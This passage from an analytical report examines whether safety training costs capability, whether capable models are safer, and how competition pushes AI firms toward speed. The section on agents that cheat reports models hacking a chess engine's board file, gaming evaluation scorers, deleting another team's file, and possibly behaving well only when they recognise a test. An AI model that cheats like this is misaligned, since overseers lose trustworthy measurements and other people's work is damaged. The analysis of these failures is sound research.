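|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity with ordinary prompts | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers with ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The last row shows why refusals need a separate measure. Models trained on worked solutions produced more toxic text and refused four out of five harmless questions about right and wrong, so they became both more dangerous and less useful.

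Kini and colleagues' headline comparison makes the trade-off between capability and safety look worse than their table does. Accuracy on a mathematics test rises from 49.8% to 70.8%, while a safety score falls from 80% to 20% and a privacy score from 78% to 17%. But the safety figure comes from distilled models and the privacy figure from models trained on worked solutions, so no single kind of training produced the whole pattern. Distillation improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal data, distilled models leaked it 5% of the time, compared with 22% before distillation.

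The researchers suggest that safety declines because reasoning training changes a model's behaviour so much, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. On the toxicity prompts, the distilled model they measured had changed slightly more than the one trained by reinforcement learning, yet distillation raised toxicity much less. Safety seems to depend on what a model learns as well as on how much it changes.

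Reasoning can also make models safer if developers train it for that purpose. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, although such rankings do not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to reason about harmful requests. Models trained with this method did significantly better on the paper's safety tests than two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, which are strong at general reasoning.

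Reasoning training creates extra safety work because a developer has to test the model again, and perhaps repeat some of its safety training, after each major gain in reasoning. A company that releases models quickly has less time for this, even if the retraining takes only minutes of computing.

### Problems without a working solution

Niu and colleagues measured only small losses of capability, which shows that developers can teach a model to refuse recognisably harmful requests while keeping nearly all of its other abilities. If this kind of safety training causes a large loss, that is a reason to look for a better method before concluding that safety and capability conflict. But the evidence comes mostly from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and even the best results include some failures. A rate of 0.2% on HarmBench means one harmful answer in 500 such requests. If Young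 is right about the shape of the frontier, removing the last failures could reduce capability much more than removing the first ones.

These experiments also had a way to tell whether training had worked. Niu and colleagues rewarded their models with the help of Llama Guard, a program that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Like the human raters in RLHF, it would be of little use against a model that conceals its aims. Training could improve such a model's safety score without reducing its ability, and still leave it dangerous.

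Young acknowledges that the theory takes the safety direction as given and cannot be used to determine whether developers have chosen the right one. If the direction they measure is 80° away from the one that matters, moving one unit along it would produce only cos 80°, or about 0.17, units of real safety, even though the measured tax could be zero.

For some dangers, the alignment tax cannot be measured yet. The tax is the difference in performance between an aligned model and an unaligned one, so there is nothing to compare until someone can build the aligned version. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes, "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance, and "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. If the only known way to avoid a danger is not to run the system, developers face the "Max Tax" case, however little performance existing safeguards take away. Ouyang and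 colleagues acknowledged a related limit in 2022, saying that their method improved the models of the day but did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

A future solution may have a very small performance tax, but researchers would still need time to find it. Low measured taxes are therefore a weak reply to Lifland, who argues for a long slowdown because he thinks researchers need years to discover how to align superintelligence. They are a better reply to a company that says the safeguards that already work would reduce performance too much.

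## Do more capable models turn out safer?

Before-and-after tests measure the alignment tax on a single model. To find out whether more capable models are safer, researchers have to compare many models from different developers. Even if safety training doesn't reduce a model's abilities, each generation of models could still be more dangerous than the last.

### Measuring general ability

The best-known comparison is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They took 26 chat models whose weights anyone can download, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and worked in four steps:

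1. They recorded each model's scores on 12 tests of ability, in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination is the capabilities component.
3. They multiplied each model's rescaled results by the weights and added them up to get its capabilities score.
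4. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, counting higher as safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

If there were only two ability tests and their scores tended to rise together, each test would have a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.4. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ability tests, so it captures most of the difference between strong and weak models.

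For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. At −100%, the safety ranking is the exact reverse of the ability ranking, so the most capable model is the least safe.

### What improves and what gets worse

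| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Ethical behaviour | Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
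| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Calibration error alone | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI (deliberately tricky questions) | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by an AI (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Misuse | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |
| Misuse | Lack of knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

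About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to ability. The 12 ability tests have an average correlation of 83% with the study's overall measure of ability, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS track ability about as well as an ordinary test of general knowledge does.

More capable models were better at recognising what is right but did not behave better. They were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games, they sought power and broke ethical rules somewhat more, although the differences between models were small.

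Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low, even a negative one. This makes the results for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) look more reassuring than they are, because the more capable models were somewhat easier to break. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between capability and safety was −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among 27 base models, which had been through only the first stage of training. One likely reason for the stronger link in base models is that weak ones cannot give useful answers to harmful requests, so they look safe. Chat training seems to have weakened this link considerably, but it made almost no difference to dangerous knowledge, where the correlation was about −90% in both groups.

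The results for calibration depend on the formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, on which lower is better, combines calibration with accuracy:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose model A is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is always 100% sure and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. B gets the better, lower score even though it is overconfident and A is not. A company that reported only Brier scores could therefore present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration. For the table, the researchers reversed both measures so that higher is better, and compared them with accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of with the capabilities component.

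### Two readings of a high correlation

A high correlation between general capability and scores on a safety benchmark may mean that progress in AI brings some kind of safety with it, or that the benchmark measures capability rather than safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

If a benchmark measures something that matters for safety and its scores rise with capability, "Safetywashing" advises safety researchers to work on something else, because larger models will probably solve the problem anyway. As an example of misuse, it cites Google DeepMind, which reported results from one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure for its Gemma models. That part checks reading comprehension with questions whose answers are in the text, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

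The correlation cannot settle which reading is right, so we have to look at what each test measures. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A more capable model repeats fewer, which helps someone asking about a medicine, but the test gives little assurance that a model able to answer correctly will do so when it has an incentive to hide the truth. Researchers also disagree about which tests measure safety and which measure capability. Ren and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a test of alignment, whereas *PropensityBench* (2025) uses its ratings to measure general capability.

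A low correlation is also ambiguous. It may mean that safety needs work of its own, or that the benchmark is poor.

Total risk could increase even if most safety scores rose with ability. A model that makes half as many factual errors but can guide a novice through making a pathogen is not safer overall. For this reason, Ren and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily get safer as it gets more capable.

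### Objections and the authors' replies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the study on LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far rather than anything inherent in the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, but they have probably also had better safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons could become positive without any change in how capability itself affects safety.

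adamk, one of the study's authors, agreed that the correlations do not establish cause and may not hold for future models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought that they made most sense among models trained in similar ways. The paper itself recommends measuring them again whenever developers adopt new training methods.

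The results for base models partly answer shash42's objection. Ability correlated with scores on TruthfulQA (69.7%) and ETHICS (70.3%), and these models had no later safety training that could explain this. So ability probably does improve performance on these two tests. But the objection is much stronger for behaviour that developers deliberately train into or out of a model.

The study also excluded closed models, including the most capable of the time, because its method needs probabilities that companies often do not release. When Ren and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on ten of the ability tests, it scored clearly higher than every open model, but they did not report how it compared on safety. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen family, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Even with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one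 time in twenty. The figures for bias and for jailbreaks written by people are therefore compatible with no relationship.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a gain. If three models of rising ability score 80.1, 80.2 and 80.3 on a safety test, the rank correlation is perfect even though the improvement is trivial. In one diagram, the paper mentions the slope of the line relating safety to ability, and the commenter nostalgebraist asked what this added. adamk replied that the authors had focused on correlations to have one standard measure, but agreed that looking at how much safety scores vary between models would be more natural. The size of the improvement matters more than the ranking to anyone deciding whether rapid progress will make AI safe enough.

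### Newer models

Later studies mostly find a weaker link between capability and safety than *Safetywashing* found between capability and truthfulness or ethics. *PropensityBench* measures how inclined AI agents are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and reports a correlation of only about 10% between capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet misbehaved much less than most of the models rated more capable.

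The relationship may also change direction as models get larger. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were generally safer, but beyond a certain size some helped too readily. A single correlation would average the two effects.

Comparing models from the same developer partly addresses shash42's objection. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

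Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. From their published scores for 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA science scores works out at only about 12%. Models of similar ability differed widely:

| Model | Science score (GPQA) | Safety on AgentHarm (0 to 1) |
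|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| Nova-Pro | 46.9% | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0% | 0.24 |

Both Llama models are from Meta and are the same size, but the newer one is far less safe on this test. The difference is probably due more to how Meta trained them than to the small gap in ability.

AgentHarm has a weakness, however, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails also counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, got the best score, 0.89. On another benchmark, where models judge records of agents' behaviour, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score may reflect incompetence or indiscriminate caution.

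Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was +2%. They also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, but the correlation weakened from −44% with 21 models to −16% with 40.

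Some of the best scores come from developers' filters rather than from the models themselves. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because the developers' filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. This protects the public from people who use the models through those filters, but the scores don't measure how the models would behave without filters.

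### Agents that cheat

Agents carry out tasks by themselves, which gives them chances to cheat. Early evidence suggested that more capable agents might cheat more. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88%, in one case by editing the file that stored the board.

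Broader tests have not confirmed this pattern. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences between the three could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs.

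Results also depend on the choice of test. Forkast reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, although AISI found nothing unusual about the model's rate.

The widest range appears in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

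| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

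The smaller differences in this table are uncertain. Because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it may not be worse than GPT-6.2 Sol. But uncertainty of this size cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

### Ability or the developer's choices?

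Gray Swan's results suggest a link between greater ability and less cheating, but they don't show that one causes the other. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the first seven places, and Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, shash42's objection applies here too, because newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability. The fall in Anthropic's cheating rate from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 could come from greater ability, better training against cheating, or both.

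Other evidence points more clearly to the developers' choices. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If general ability explained most of the differences, the same models should do well on both tests. It seems more likely that companies have worked harder on some problems than on others. AISI also concludes that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on ability.

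Training could plausibly have this effect because a model that can earn rewards in reinforcement learning by fooling the scoring system may learn to do so. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer that pushes for high scores with badly designed tasks could therefore make a model both more capable and more inclined to cheat.

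To separate the two causes properly, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without measures against cheating, and repeat this for models of different abilities. Gray Swan's comparison cannot do that, but it does show that a company can have one of the most capable models and one of the lowest cheating rates, so speed and safety do not seem to conflict strongly for this kind of misbehaviour.

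A low measured rate of misbehaviour may still overstate how safe a model is, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of cases when it tried to work out the purpose of one of Apollo Research's tests. A more capable model might guess correctly more often, and its safety scores could then improve even if its behaviour in real use did not.

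The harm from cheating also depends on how many tasks agents carry out and how much damage each incident does. If agents cheat in 14.1% of 100,000 tasks, there are 14,100 incidents. If the rate falls to 4.1% but the number of tasks rises to a million, there are 41,000. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an attempt to cheat. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

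## Does competition make firms give up safety for speed?

How carefully a company trains and tests its AI systems is partly a business decision, which its rivals affect. If care takes time and the first company to reach a goal earns most of the reward, each has a reason to take a little less care than the others. Several economic models show how this can lead companies to take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Their results differ on when this happens and whether more competitors make it worse.

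### Winning by skimping on precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

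A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and five teams choose one-fifth. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, and with more rivals that happens less often.

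The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. This is awkward for supporters of oversight, because a regulator that makes companies publish their capabilities also informs their competitors.

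More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

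Each firm in the model also expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

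A toy model, much simpler than theirs, illustrates the logic. Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to x, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Firm i then expects

[xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σxⱼ²] / Σxⱼ

where the sums run over all the firms, including firm i. Each firm chooses the share that is best for it, given what the others choose. When all of them end up at the same share, it is

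x = (1 − 1/n)/(3 − 1/n)

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

In the five-firm race, each firm expects a net loss, but none quits because a firm that quits gives up its one-in-five chance of the prize and still faces a 29% chance of disaster. Even if the other four relaxed a little after it left, the risk would fall only to 27%. All five would be better off if they agreed to limit their shares to 0.10, since each would then expect to gain 0.08. But a firm that secretly raised its share to 0.22 while the others kept to the agreement would expect to gain 0.13, so the agreement would need enforcement.

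*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about rival states. If a disaster would hurt both states equally, whoever caused it, each expects the same harm from it whether it races or yields, so only the fear of coming second affects its choice. This argument holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A state that thought its own haste would make a disaster more likely would still have a reason to slow down.

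In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and with less risk, which eases the trade-off between speed and safety. Conversely, a limit on computing power could make a small industry less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

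The number of competitors may not matter this much. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more reduces recklessness. In that model, how reckless the race can become depends only on the most reckless player. The toy model falls between the two results. A single firm would win while spending almost nothing on speed, so the risk would be near zero. A second firm raises the risk to 20%, and any number of further firms adds at most another 13 percentage points. Merging five companies into two may therefore reduce the risk much less than stopping the last two from racing.

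The models also differ on whether a company that slows down alone achieves anything. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should respond to a believable commitment by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. The toy model gives the same result. If one of two firms commits to a share of 0.10, the other's best response is about 0.15, down from 0.20. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%, and the committed firm's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. That firm would still do better to break its promise once its rival had slowed, so a public announcement would not be enough to make the commitment believable.

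### How much speed comes from rivalry?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how strong the pressure would have to be. He applies his earlier scenario, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, to three competing labs. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers its estimate of the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

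Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, π is the commercial prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win that prize. Gan sets r at 0.25%, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle for three labs is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the labs act together, the hurdle is only 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize at any common speed and they count the whole danger, whereas each lab acting alone counts a third of it.

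| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

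These results provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter to produce such a race, but not whether it matters that much in reality. The best common rule also accounts only for the labs' joint interests, not those of their customers, who might object to waiting almost six years.

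Gan also models rules that require safety work but don't limit speed. If every lab must use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6%, but it would fall further if the labs did not speed up. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord can lower the danger without slowing the race. The model probably exaggerates how far labs would speed up, though, because its labs don't consider customers' payments when they allocate compute. At 25% safety and 75% research, a lab would have no compute left to serve customers.

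Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Nobody knows how large the prize is, which is a reason to doubt the more hopeful account of voluntary commitments.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

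### When rivals restrain each other

Firms that care only about profit can still stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, and can pause and resume at will. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

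The paper concentrates on strategies in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Under these strategies, racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low. When risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. At levels in between, both are possible, and firms' expectations can determine which one occurs, because each firm will race if it expects its rival to race and hold back if it expects restraint.

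Part of the calculation is simple. If the disaster risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, two equal firms at the safety limit earn more by pacing than by racing when the risk exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, pacing gives profit growth of 5%. Racing adds another five percentage points, so the firms prefer it unless the yearly risk is above 5%. At a risk of 4%, even two firms that cooperated perfectly would race. The cause would then be that they ignore the public's losses, and ending the competition between them would not help.

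Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because firms can use the information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut precautions further. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can start racing again if a rival cheats, but a company that can hide a new AI system for months can build a lead before its rival reacts. AI companies make repeated decisions, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, and it supports letting outsiders see what companies have built but not yet released.

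People may not respond as calmly as the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players in a two-player game to make unsafe choices. The game is weak evidence about companies, where lawyers and boards also influence decisions, but it suggests that monitoring a rival closely could deter cheating and also provoke a firm that sees it is behind into making unsafe choices.

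### Why companies cannot simply agree

If every company would gain from a slower race, the obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would endanger the public.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. They also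 cite the July open letter, in which employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Yet the race models describe the case in which individual decisions fail. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law that slowed every company would therefore avoid their main objection.

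Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He sought a narrow antitrust waiver for this purpose, but Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour, though it might not protect an agreement to limit the speed of development.

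There is good reason to be wary of an exemption, because companies might want to slow down together for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how often AI firms release new products. A cartel that maximised the firms' joint profit would release less often than competing firms, because it would gain nothing from taking customers from its own members. A planner who also counted the benefits to users would release more often than either. This comparison leaves out the danger of disaster, which could reverse the planner's choice. Even so, an outsider watching the pace of releases could not tell whether firms had slowed down for safety or for profit.

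### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now, or test it first and perhaps release it later. Releasing first wins customers, but it also reveals whether the product is safe, and a rival can learn from the result because AI firms build their products in similar ways.

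The table applies their formulas to an example and gives each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars. In the example, a safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs its maker $100 million, and the maker then withdraws it. The firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe. Firms that release together split the gains and losses, while a firm that releases first keeps 75% of the market when the other enters.

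| Chance that the products are unsafe | Chance that testing detects an unsafe product | Both release now | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 17.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| 58% | 100% | 13.0 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| 65% | 100% | 2.5 | −3.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 63% | 75% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

When the chance of an unsafe product is 55%, each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release and earn $17.5 million instead of the $22.5 million they would have earned if both had waited. At 58%, a firm prefers to release now only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. At 65%, the risk is high enough that both wait.

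The last row shows the opposite problem. Testing now misses a quarter of unsafe products, so a firm learns more from a rival's release. Each firm wants the other to take the risk, so both wait, although they would earn more if both released. In this example, they lose only a little profit by waiting. When the harm to society would be large, Choi and colleagues find that it is generally better for neither firm to release in the first period. The profit lost by waiting for a rival is therefore a real drawback of competition for ordinary products, but a weak argument against delay when the feared harm is catastrophic.

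Releasing a product is a good way to learn whether it is safe only if the company can undo the release. For example, a single firm whose product has a 55% chance of being unsafe might expect to lose $10 million in the first period. If it can withdraw an unsafe product, it also expects to earn $45 million in the second period, so releasing is worth $35 million overall. If it cannot, the losses continue and it expects to lose $20 million overall. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or reverse an attack that the model has already helped carry out.

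Choi and colleagues summarise two other models of how quickly to adopt a risky technology. Gans (2025) examined proposals to delay adoption until people fully understand AI's harms, and found that whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them. If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, a delay teaches them little. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that society should adopt a risky technology slowly at first, then faster as it learns about the risks. A limited release to a few thousand users follows the same logic, provided that a failure among those users would stay small.

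Making companies pay for harm would help, but would not end the race. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm makes the socially best decision when its liability is

L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. If consumers gain $4 for every dollar of profit, the right liability is a fifth of the harm. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. With two firms, the advantage of going first still pushes them to release early. Choi and colleagues therefore think that direct rules based on risk, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

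### What companies have done

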